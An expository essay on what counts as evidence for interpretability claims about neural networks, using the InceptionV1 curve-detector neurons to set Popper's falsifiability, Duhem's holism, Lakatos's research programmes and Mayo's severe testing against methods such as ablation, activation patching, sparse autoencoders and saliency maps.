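# Intuition and Hypothesis Testing in the Science of Deep Learning: What Counts as Evidence for an Explanation of a Neural Network

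## Claims about the inside of neural networks, and two ways of backing them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on the result. Training sets the weights automatically, starting with random values and adjusting them slightly over a very large number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

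Training produces a working program that no person wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training procedure but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it. This is true even though anyone who holds the weights can compute the output for any input and inspect every intermediate number. For example, one small network learned to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division, as on a clock face. A person might do this by ordinary carrying, but the network used Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised this only in retrospect, although they had the weights the whole time.

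An interpretability claim describes what goes on inside a trained network and how that produces the network's behaviour. "This neuron detects curves" is an interpretability claim, whereas "the network gets nine photographs in ten right" describes only the outputs. An interpretability claim leaves out nearly all of the weights, so it is useful only if the omitted weights matter little for the behaviour in question. Sharkey and colleagues hold that understanding a network's decisions means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

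### The vocabulary of the field

A *neuron* is a unit of the network, and its *activation* is the number it produces for a given input. In a common design, the activation is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The x's are activations in the previous layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the sum is negative, the activation is zero, and researchers say that the neuron does not fire.

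A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, either in one neuron or in a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons in a layer. Confusingly, people also use the word for the internal component that represents the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two meanings with a distinction borrowed from philosophy, in which a curve in a photograph is the content and the neuron that encodes it is the vehicle. A *circuit* is a small part of a network, made up of a few features and the weights that connect them, that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour.

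Some tools examine a network without changing it. A *saliency map* is a heatmap over an input that marks the parts that supposedly mattered most to the output, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. Most methods compute it from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a picture contains a curve, that information is present in the layer, but the rest of the network may not use it.

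Other tools interfere with the network. In an *ablation*, researchers switch off part of it, usually by setting that part's activations to zero or to their average value, and see what changes. *Activation patching* is more selective, because it replaces activations from one run with activations from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the activations, then run the Colosseum sentence again while overwriting one layer with the saved activations. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. Everything the two sentences share, such as the language and the grammar, stays constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it is often useful to divide the shift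 by the whole gap between the two ordinary runs. A score of 0 then means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it moved the result all the way to that of the Louvre run.

Single neurons often make poor units of study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five such meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A leading hypothesis for why neurons have several meanings, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which is based on this idea, is a second network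 trained to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will correspond to one feature.

### One neuron and the claim that it detects curves

Neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 is among the most closely studied neurons in any network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week studying it and nine related neurons, but the work took months. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), they concluded that each of the ten responds to curved lines and edges at one preferred orientation, and that together they cover all orientations.

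A researcher working by intuition would run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that make the neuron fire most strongly. These show arcs that bend the same way. The researcher could also use feature visualization, in which a computer adjusts an image until the neuron fires as hard as possible, and that produces curves too. The claim now looks right. Cammarata and his co-authors write of their own experience, "we understood the basics of curves at our first glance at them." This is an intuition-based method, one that supports a claim mainly by showing people something that looks or sounds right to them.

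Yet the pictures could look like this even if the claim were wrong. Many of the images that excite neuron 379 most are photographs of clocks, so it might detect clocks. The top images are also an unusual sample, because the neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, and it fires strongly so rarely that strong activations do not show up on an ordinary histogram.

*Curve Detectors* went beyond visual inspection. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated pictures and curves facing the wrong way, and his labels separated cleanly by activation level. But when he and his colleagues scaled the labels up to the whole collection of photographs, most curves seemed to fall in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. They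 then weighted each activation level by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, and on that measure curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. That fits the claim only if one accepts their view that much of the remainder consists of mislabelled images and misfires.

Artificial images gave cleaner evidence. Drawn curves of known orientation and radius raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The team also ran a test that could have counted against the claim. They drew sharp angles to check whether the neuron would respond to any shape with the right slope, and it fired more strongly as they rounded the angles into arcs.

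*Curve Detectors* also separates four things people may mean by "detects curves": that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that the neuron fires for curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that nothing else makes it fire to any important degree; and that the family of neurons covers all orientations. All four concern what makes the neuron fire, but a full interpretability claim must also state what the network does with the signal afterwards.

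A researcher who prefers to test hypotheses would start from that gap, state in advance what they would observe if the claim were true and if it were false, and then check. Suppose the network relies on neuron 379 to recognise round things. Ablating it should then lower accuracy on pictures of wheels, plates and clocks but barely change accuracy on pictures without curves. Among the ten curve neurons, ablating those that respond more exclusively to curves should also lower accuracy more. If the losses are the same for round and angular objects, or no larger than the loss from ablating a random neuron in the same layer, that is evidence against the claim. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, offer nearly this prediction as the strongest in a graded series of hypotheses. They pair it with a rival hypothesis that the network represents curves as a direction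 across many neurons, in which case zeroing that direction should lower accuracy more than ablating any single neuron.

The neighbouring curve neurons might make up for the loss of one, so a researcher has to decide before running this test whether finding no drop would count against the claim or call for ablating the whole family. Published ablations give the prediction some indirect support. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports, in its review of earlier work, that ablating orientation-selective filters (groups of units that share weights) in shallow layers harms classification more than ablating unselective ones. But orientation is a simpler property than curvature, and a loss of overall accuracy does not show whether accuracy fell most for round objects.

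Besides removing parts of a network, researchers can test an explanation by using it to build neurons. If they know how the curve neurons work, they should be able to make some. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of a small network by hand, and the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

A later case study of neuron 379, in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), found images that excite and inhibit the neuron at once, some with a favoured curve in one spot and an opposing curve in another. A list of the images that excite the neuron most would tend to miss these. The ten neurons also leave gaps in the orientations they cover. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to find further curve detectors that fill most of these gaps.

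Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, then questioned whether single directions are the right unit of description. They reasoned that if the network stores orientation as one continuous loop, any method that looks for single directions will split the loop into pieces, while a dictionary whose items are small groups of directions should recover it whole. One group did stay active across all orientations. Three simple wave patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in its contribution as a drawn curve turned. The researchers compared this with a random baseline, because enough waves can fit anything. On their account, the single neurons and the SAE items each capture only part of one structure. "This neuron detects curves" may fairly describe when neuron 379 fires but be a poor guide to how the network represents curves.

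### Leavitt and Morcos on intuition

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, wrote their 2020 paper because they thought the field relied too heavily on the first approach. Much of the field's work, they argued, builds intuition from striking individual examples, and assumes that the method reflects something real about the network and that the examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. They use an example from statistics to show how untested intuition can fail. Most of a bell curve's mass is near its centre in one or two dimensions, but in a thousand dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell at a fixed distance from the centre. Intuition from low dimensions can mislead in the same way about neural networks, which have far more dimensions than anyone can picture.

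They think the main impediment is a shortage of clear hypotheses that a result could refute. Researchers seldom say what they would expect to see if the supposed mechanism were absent. Visualization makes this worse, because a vivid picture makes people feel they understand the network whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers also don't check often enough whether what a method measures matters to how the network functions. For example, a neuron may respond strongly to curves but have no effect on the network's output.

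Leavitt and Morcos also object to the lack of numbers. Nobody can inspect pictures across enough models, settings and inputs to establish a general pattern, and researchers can unintentionally choose flattering pictures to show. Finally, many methods are meant to help people understand a network, but few researchers run controlled experiments to test whether they do. Leavitt and Morcos trace these failings through research on saliency maps and on single neurons.

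They call intuition an indispensable first step and write that "all else being equal, an intuitive method is strictly preferable to an unintuitive method." A method that tests nothing itself can still be useful if it suggests a hypothesis that researchers then test by other means. The list of top images for neuron 379 was useful in this way, because it gave researchers the idea of drawing artificial curves.

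The same technique can be used to explore or to test. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, in which researchers patch a network one component at a time to see what matters, from confirmatory patching, in which they check that a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour. Looking at photographs can also be a test, as it was when Cammarata labelled them blind.

*Curve Detectors* takes a different approach to the worry about illusions and studies the neurons from many perspectives: "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big." Olah and colleagues similarly gave seven separate arguments about the curve neurons, which they thought together met the standards of neuroscience. This argument has merit, since a fluke is unlikely to survive seven kinds of scrutiny, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether the perspectives could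 have disagreed. Top images, feature visualizations and rotated photographs all measure what excites the neuron, so they may all miss the same thing. The handmade network and the study of how later layers use the curve neurons are more independent, so they add more evidence.

Sharkey and colleagues, most of whom work in the field, say that mistaking hypotheses for conclusions is regrettably common. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) tested two ways of explaining language models that looked plausible under standard tools but failed once the researchers added controls.

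### Why more now depends on the answer

When interpretability claims circulated mainly among researchers, a wrong one wasted some of their time. Now people propose using these claims to evaluate AI systems. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer could use them to find the cause of a known fault, catch a model that gives right answers for bad reasons, or anticipate failures before release. They add that this works only if the claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current ones fall short.

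According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), the European Union's AI Act mandates explainability for high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Using interpretability to support a credible claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a harder problem, and it remains largely unsolved even for models whose weights are public. For medicine, where clinicians must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) recommends that regulators require empirical evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that seeing inside the model is enough.

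## What falsification asks of an explanation

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, and Leavitt and Morcos open their paper with a remark on falsifiability by Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher who made the idea famous. The idea grew out of his suspicion of theories that fit everything. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled the Vienna of 1919, where his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because their theories seemed to explain whatever happened. He once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and when Popper asked how he could be so sure, he cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience presumably now included one more case.

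Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian can explain both by saying that each man feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to act. No behaviour would count against Adler's theory, so its agreement with any particular behaviour is no evidence for it.

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers could see such stars only during an eclipse. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed one, and astronomers could measure the shift by comparing eclipse photographs with photographs of the same stars at night. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people who did not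 know the theory would have expected something else.

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper explains the logic behind this. No number of observations can prove a general statement, but a single one can refute it, as a black swan refutes "all swans are white". Popper therefore proposes to call a statement empirical only if some possible observation could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical, while "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not. The more possible observations a statement rules out, the more information it contains about the world. Popper calls a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", but only for the time being, and he denies that passing tests shows it to be true or even probable.

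Popper meant falsifiability to distinguish empirical science from everything else, and he did not treat everything else as false or meaningless. He had no doubt that Freud and Adler were right about some things.

A researcher could hold the claim that neuron 379 detects curves the way Adler held his theory. Most photographs contain a curve somewhere, so a believer can find one in nearly any picture that activates the neuron and dismiss the other cases as misfires. The claim becomes falsifiable once researchers say which images should leave the neuron's activation low, and how low. Cammarata and his co-authors risked refuting the claim by testing sharp angles, which could have activated the neuron as much as smooth arcs did.

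### Which assumption to blame

When the same team's scaled-up labels seemed to count against their claim, they partly blamed errors in the labels. They may well have been right, but a researcher can always offer an explanation of this kind. Popper raised this as an objection to his own criterion, noting that one can escape any refutation by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, changing a definition or refusing to accept the observation.

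In the chapter *Physical Theory and Experiment* (Duhem, 1976; first published in French in 1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why this escape is always open. He argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because a prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with other assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, and the experiment does not show which.

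Duhem's example comes from optics. The physicist Franz Neumann held that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that, if this were so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that light consists of simple periodic vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness, and that the darkening of a photographic plate records it. Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone could save Neumann's hypothesis by using the average potential energy as the measure of brightness instead. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess the seat of an illness from the state of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and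 examine each wheel.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if they change their other beliefs drastically enough, even by deciding that they hallucinated the contrary evidence. Textbooks often combine the two views as the Duhem–Quine thesis, but the philosopher Gillies treats them as separate claims. Duhem wrote about groups of hypotheses in physics, whereas Quine thought we test the whole of science against experience. Duhem's more modest claim is the one relevant to laboratory work.

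An ablation experiment on neuron 379 shows how many assumptions a simple test can involve. To get from "this neuron detects curves, and the network uses it to recognise round things" to the prediction that setting it to zero will lower accuracy mainly on round things, researchers have to assume at least the following:

1. Zero is a fair stand-in for "no curve here". For neuron 379 this is plausible, because it is silent in 89 per cent of cases anyway. With a neuron that is seldom silent, a zero would give later layers an input they hardly ever receive.
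2. No other part of the network makes up for the loss, such as the neighbouring curve neurons.
3. The network has no easier route to the answer. It might recognise a wheel from the car around it.
4. The pictures in the round group contain arcs of the size and orientation that the neuron responds to, and the other pictures mostly do not.
5. Accuracy is a sensitive enough measure. The network can become much less confident that a picture shows a clock and still rank "clock" first.
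6. Any neuron that serves as a comparison is a fair match, for instance in how often and how strongly it fires.
7. The code switches off the intended neuron, and there are enough pictures to tell a real drop from chance.

If accuracy on round things does not fall, a defender of the claim can blame any item on the list, and some of these excuses would be reasonable. There is evidence for the excuse about other neurons. In one study that Leavitt and Morcos review, ablating units one at a time suggested that units that respond selectively to particular image classes matter no more than the others, but ablating many together suggested that selectivity helps a little. An unwelcome result from ablating one neuron may therefore reflect redundancy more than what that neuron does.

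The assumptions can also let a false claim pass the test. If the comparison neuron is almost always inactive, removing neuron 379 will reduce accuracy more than removing the comparison neuron, whatever neuron 379 detects, and a careless researcher will count the difference as support for the claim.

People who study networks are nevertheless better off than Duhem's physicist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers' observations of a network are exact, that their experiments are perfectly reproducible, and that they can intervene at any point in the network. They don't need a theory of telescopes or photographic plates to read the activations. Like the watchmaker, they can check several items on the list separately, for instance by ablating the whole family of curve neurons or by measuring confidence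 as well as accuracy. The assumptions that remain hard to isolate are about meaning, namely what counts as a round object and whether an inactive neuron means that the network itself has registered no curve.

Duhem also describes a rule for when a scientist may explain away a failed prediction, and he illustrates it with an ablation. A physiologist believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry movement and the back roots carry sensation. He cuts a front root and expects the affected part of the body to lose movement but keep feeling. If something else happens, he may not attribute it to a secondary cause unless a special experiment has given evidence of that cause. Under the same rule, researchers studying neural networks may appeal to backup neurons only after an experiment has shown that such neurons exist. Popper's answer was similar. He agreed that evading falsification is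 always logically possible, and proposed to define the empirical method as one that excludes such evasion.

### When it is reasonable to protect a claim

Rules against excuses can be too strict, because a young theory often deserves protection. Duhem left the decision of when to abandon a theory to the "good sense" of physicists. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles with one correction after another, and gave it up when Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Biot could have revised some other assumption without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought further resistance would have lacked good sense. Duhem conceded that good sense is vague and does not become clear to everyone at the same time, so the two sides can argue for a long time, each convinced that it is being reasonable.

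The philosopher Imre Lakatos looked for a firmer standard in his theory of research programmes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members agree to keep, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when results go against them. Lakatos thought this was normal, since all theories face what he called "an ocean of counterexamples". He judged a programme by whether its adjustments led to successful new predictions. LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, which summarises a talk he gave on the subject, says that good theories predict startling new facts, such as the return of Halley's comet or the bending of starlight.

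The discovery of Neptune shows what he had in mind. Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. This was more than a convenient excuse because it showed where to point a telescope, and they found the planet there. Later astronomers also proposed an unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its calculated path, but nobody ever found it.

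In interpretability, the idea that networks represent features serves as what Lakatos called a hard core. When researchers found neurons with several unrelated meanings, they kept that idea and gave up the assumption that each feature has its own neuron. By Lakatos's standard, superposition, which replaced that assumption, has to lead to new facts, and it has led to some. It gave reason to expect that the curve detectors missing from the family of ten were spread across other neurons, and Gorton found most of them with sparse autoencoders.

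A larger SAE tends to split what a smaller one treated as a single feature, so that "dog" becomes several breeds, and the splitting doesn't naturally stop at any size. If researchers respond to this problem by saying that a dictionary was too small or too large, without having said beforehand what the right size would be, they protect the core hypothesis without risking a failed prediction. A rule for choosing the size would be the kind of adjustment Lakatos approved of if it also predicted which features a new network would contain.

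### How much a passed test is worth

Passed tests need care as well as failed ones, because a false claim can still agree with the data when the test is lenient. The American philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the error if the claim were false. Her account develops Popper's demand for risky predictions and focuses on how often a procedure would pass a false claim, which researchers can try to estimate.

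Invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose a researcher considers a claim about a neuron as likely to be true as false. A true claim of this kind would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a false one would pass 90 per cent of the time. The claim passes. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the researcher should now believe the claim to this degree:

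(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 0.51

The test has raised the researcher's confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to about 51. If a false claim would have passed only 5 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 95 per cent. A true claim passes both tests equally often, so a researcher who thinks only about what should happen if the claim is true will see no difference between the tests.

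Passing many lenient tests adds little support for a claim. A claim that passed seven of them would reach a probability of about 59 per cent, even if the results were independent, and it would take 55 passes in a row to match one pass of the stricter test. Agreement among many perspectives therefore does not by itself make a claim safe. Seven lines of evidence can be very strong or nearly worthless, depending on how likely each was to come out the same way if the claim were false.

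Popper and Mayo would both object to the form of the calculation. Popper denied that evidence makes theories probable, and Mayo attaches error rates to tests rather than probabilities to hypotheses. All three approaches still lead to the same practical advice to look for a test that a false claim would be likely to fail.

The top images for neuron 379 are closer to the lenient test, since a detector of clocks, wheels or plates would also have top images full of curves. The drawings were a more severe test, because a clock detector should respond only weakly to a bare arc on a plain background. But a test is severe only against particular mistakes. If it were wrong to think that later layers use the neuron's signal to recognise objects, the drawings could not have shown it, because nothing in those experiments depended on later layers.

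Nobody knows exactly how often a false claim would pass a test. Researchers can estimate this by running the same procedure on a network that cannot contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights, and counting how often the procedure still seems to find it. Without such an estimate, they may mistake an easy prediction for a demanding one.

### Four grades of hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos describe how to make a hypothesis more demanding. They start with a very weak hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to a feature, then revise it into weak, average and strong versions. Their example is general and mentions curves only in the strong version, but the claim about neuron 379 and its neighbours can be strengthened through the same stages.

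The *very weak* hypothesis is that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how the network functions. Here it would be "curve neurons are the foundation of how InceptionV1 recognises objects". No observation would refute this, because nobody has said what would be different if curve neurons were not the foundation. If ablating them changed nothing, a defender could reply that their role may be indirect. Leavitt and Morcos remark that whether such a hypothesis is true depends more on the meaning of words than on science.

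The *weak* hypothesis predicts that if selectivity for curves is important to the network, some neurons should respond selectively to curves. A search that found none would refute it. According to the encyclopedia article *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)*, Popper regarded unrestricted statements of the form "there is an X somewhere" as unempirical. But a single network has a finite number of neurons, so researchers could in principle finish the search if they first defined how selective a neuron must be.

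The hypothesis is weak because finding curve neurons would show so little. Among thousands of neurons, a few might favour curves by chance, so a researcher needs to know how many to expect in a network where curves play no special role. The neurons might also exist without being important. Going from "if curves are important, we should find curve neurons" to "we found curve neurons, so curves are important" is a logical error, although an easy one to make when looking at a good picture.

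The *average* hypothesis makes a causal claim. If the network needs curve selectivity to reach its best accuracy on photographs outside its training set, ablating curve neurons should lower that accuracy. Replacing "important" with "necessary" lets the hypothesis predict the outcome of a specific experiment. Unchanged or improved accuracy would refute it, subject to the assumptions about redundancy and the rest. However, many false claims would also pass this test. Removing almost any neuron that does useful work might lower accuracy, so a drop is consistent with the neurons detecting clocks, or edges, or nothing that a person could name. The test provides evidence about whether the neurons matter, but hardly any about whether they matter as curve detectors.

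The *strong* hypothesis closes that gap by predicting a pattern of damage, as the ablation test proposed earlier for neuron 379 did. Removing the neuron should harm performance on images with curves, and the harm should grow with the neuron's selectivity. Equal harm to round and angular objects would count against the hypothesis, and so would harm unrelated to selectivity. A neuron that detected clocks would probably fail this test, since removing it should not affect performance on plates and wheels.

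Leavitt and Morcos pair this hypothesis with a rival, that the network relies more on a direction across many neurons. The rival fails if ablating single neurons does as much damage as removing the direction. Testing two hypotheses is an improvement, because the result has to count against one of them.

Even the strong version has weak points. Removing a direction that runs through many neurons may remove more total activity than removing one neuron, which would cause a larger drop whichever hypothesis were true. Researchers could guard against this by also removing random directions that carry as much activity. Refuting one hypothesis also does not establish the other. Duhem made this point about light. Measuring its speed in water seemed to decide between particles and waves in an ether, until James Clerk Maxwell showed that light might be an electrical disturbance instead. Curves also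 have a third possible explanation, which is that the network stores orientation as a continuous loop, as Fel and colleagues argue. In that case, single neurons and single directions each describe only part of the representation. Researchers need other considerations, such as simplicity, to choose among explanations that all survive the tests.

Leavitt and Morcos also say that the strong hypothesis separates what is necessary for the network from what is sufficient, which is more than ablation can show. By their own account, ablating single neurons cannot show that selectivity is sufficient for good performance. Nor can it show that a network needs to learn selective neurons, because the network was trained with those neurons and has come to depend on them. In an earlier study, they trained networks with a penalty on neurons' selectivity for particular image classes. These networks performed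 about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. So a network may rely on selective neurons after training even though it could have learned to perform well without them.

### Whether the field has agreed tests

Researchers have to agree on what would count as the failure of an explanation. Duhem noticed that the physicists of any period accept some assumptions without testing them, and look elsewhere for the error when a prediction fails. Thomas Kuhn made such agreement central to his account of science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by elsiejang1, explains that Kuhn's paradigm is a shared framework of concepts, methods and standards that defines what counts as legitimate work. Researchers work within it until there are too many observations they can't explain. The field then enters a crisis, and a new framework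 eventually takes over. A field that has not yet settled on any framework is pre-paradigmatic. Its members may all accept that claims should be falsifiable and still disagree about whether a given result has falsified one.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and his co-authors described interpretability as a field with no consensus about what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. Some colleagues wanted a numerical score for interpretability and others wanted experiments with users. *Zoom In* proposed a third model, natural science, in which researchers make empirical claims about a particular network and accept falsifiability as the standard. Small circuits suit this well, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

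Lee Sharkey, first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued in June 2025 that the field has never been pre-paradigmatic, elsiejang1 reports. He said it inherited a framework from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of mind through artificial neural networks. That framework included the idea that networks represent things, often across many units and in a hierarchy from simple to abstract, and the practice of damaging or silencing a part to find out what it does. The standard of success carried over too. Neuroscientists celebrated a neuron that fires at pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers celebrated one in an image classifier that fires for Donald Trump. Sharkey thinks the real problem is that the inherited framework has not served neuroscience very well, and that the version built on SAEs is now in crisis.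 He lists the lack of a definition of "feature" among that version's unsolved problems.

Sharkey has the stronger argument about history, since researchers who all look for features and run ablations do share a framework. But the shared standard he describes, finding a unit that represents something interesting, corresponds to the weak hypothesis of Leavitt and Morcos. It defines success but gives researchers little guidance on which result should make them withdraw a claim. Olah and his co-authors have the stronger case on the narrower question of whether the field has agreed tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to write the missing standard into the field's definition, counting an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is falsifiable, causal and concerned with real parts of the model.

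### Exploring before there is anything to test

A reasonable objection is that it is too early to demand falsifiable hypotheses. Naturalists collected specimens long before anyone had a theory of evolution, and a field that does not yet know its basic units may gain more from exploring than from refuting hypotheses that no one has good reason to hold. The early researchers of curve neurons, for example, had to look at photographs before they could form a falsifiable hypothesis.

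Popper could accept most of this. He separated how someone comes to an idea from whether the idea is justified, a distinction that philosophers usually call discovery and justification. He left the first question to psychology. He did not believe in a logical method for having ideas, and thought that every discovery contains "an irrational element" or creative intuition. Testing starts only once someone has put the idea forward. A hypothesis about a neuron may come from a heatmap, a striking photograph or a dream, and its origin has no bearing on whether it is justified.

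In his reply, he defends looking as a source of hypotheses, with the limit that photographs that suggested a claim can't also test it, because the researcher chose the claim to fit them. A test needs observations that could have contradicted the claim. In the work on curves, the drawn arcs and angles provided such observations.

Popper says less about which hypotheses deserve a test. A large network allows far more possible claims than anyone could check, and this is the strongest reason to spend time exploring. A researcher who has looked at a neuron for a week will probably propose better hypotheses than one who has not, even though looking doesn't prove them.

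Exploration also brings in assumptions. Some researchers work from the smallest parts upward to study models "without a priori theories", as Olah put it in 2023. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, reply that these researchers still choose which parts to examine, at what level and under which conditions, and which response to measure, and that the work relies heavily on human interpretation of the results. Researchers can be misled for years by an assumption they have not noticed, but they can test it once they have made it explicit.

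SAEs are a good example because a network's features appear to emerge from them without prior assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE already assumes that features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time, and that each corresponds to a direction. Common designs also assume that a feature is not usually both faint and important. These claims about networks could be false, and training an SAE doesn't test them, because it produces a list of sparse directions whether or not they hold. Someone who finds an item on the list that seems to mean "curve" therefore has a promising hypothesis that depends on those assumptions. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have nevertheless defended qualitative research as a source of evidence in its own right, so the question remains how much careful inspection can establish before anyone runs a test.

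## Evidence from looking: heatmaps, pictures of neurons and example inputs

How much researchers can establish by carefully inspecting a heatmap or a picture of a neuron depends partly on how they made it. Each is calculated in several steps, and any of those steps can affect the result.

### Making a heatmap and a neuron picture

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of one of the network's outputs, such as its score for "cat", with respect to each pixel in one photograph. Pixels with large gradients appear bright. If the score were 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two pixels, the gradient would be 3 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so the map would show x₁ as thirty times more important. In a real network the gradient also depends on the photograph, and it describes only the effect of very small changes to the pixels.

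There are many variants. *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the blank image. *Guided BackProp* sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the layers. *Grad-CAM* uses a late layer, where the activations form a stack of coarse grids. It weights each grid by its average gradient and adds the grids up, which gives broad patches instead of fine lines.

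Someone who sees a heatmap highlight a cat's ears will probably conclude that the network recognised the cat by its ears. They are inferring both that those pixels influenced the score and that the network responded to them as ears, rather than as two sharp edges against a pale wall.

Researchers make a picture of a neuron by repeating a similar calculation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with random noise, work out how to change each pixel so that the neuron fires more strongly, change the image a little and repeat. Without constraints, this produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron very strongly. To avoid this, researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive, or use a second model trained on real images to keep the result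 realistic. The last option gives the most lifelike pictures, but it can be unclear what came from the neuron and what came from the second model.

When a picture has been optimized to excite a neuron, the viewer infers that it shows what the neuron detects. Olah and his co-authors point out that such pictures have an advantage over photographs, because optimization can separate what makes a neuron fire from what merely tends to accompany it. They also show how one picture can mislead. The optimized image for one neuron had two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. They then reinterpreted the neuron as detecting fur texture. The photographs that excited it broadly fit this interpretation, though one showed a spoon.

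### The case for looking

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) defend visual inspection by arguing that summary statistics leave out information. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. Plots show that one is a loose cloud of points and another a smooth curve, a difference that doesn't appear in the statistics.

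A summary number is useful when researchers know what it measures. Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability researchers often define a score, claim that it tracks some interesting property and then measure the score carefully. The error bars don't show whether the score tracks the property. They give an example from their own work, in which they changed how they trained dictionaries of features. The summary statistics looked promising, and they found that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features.

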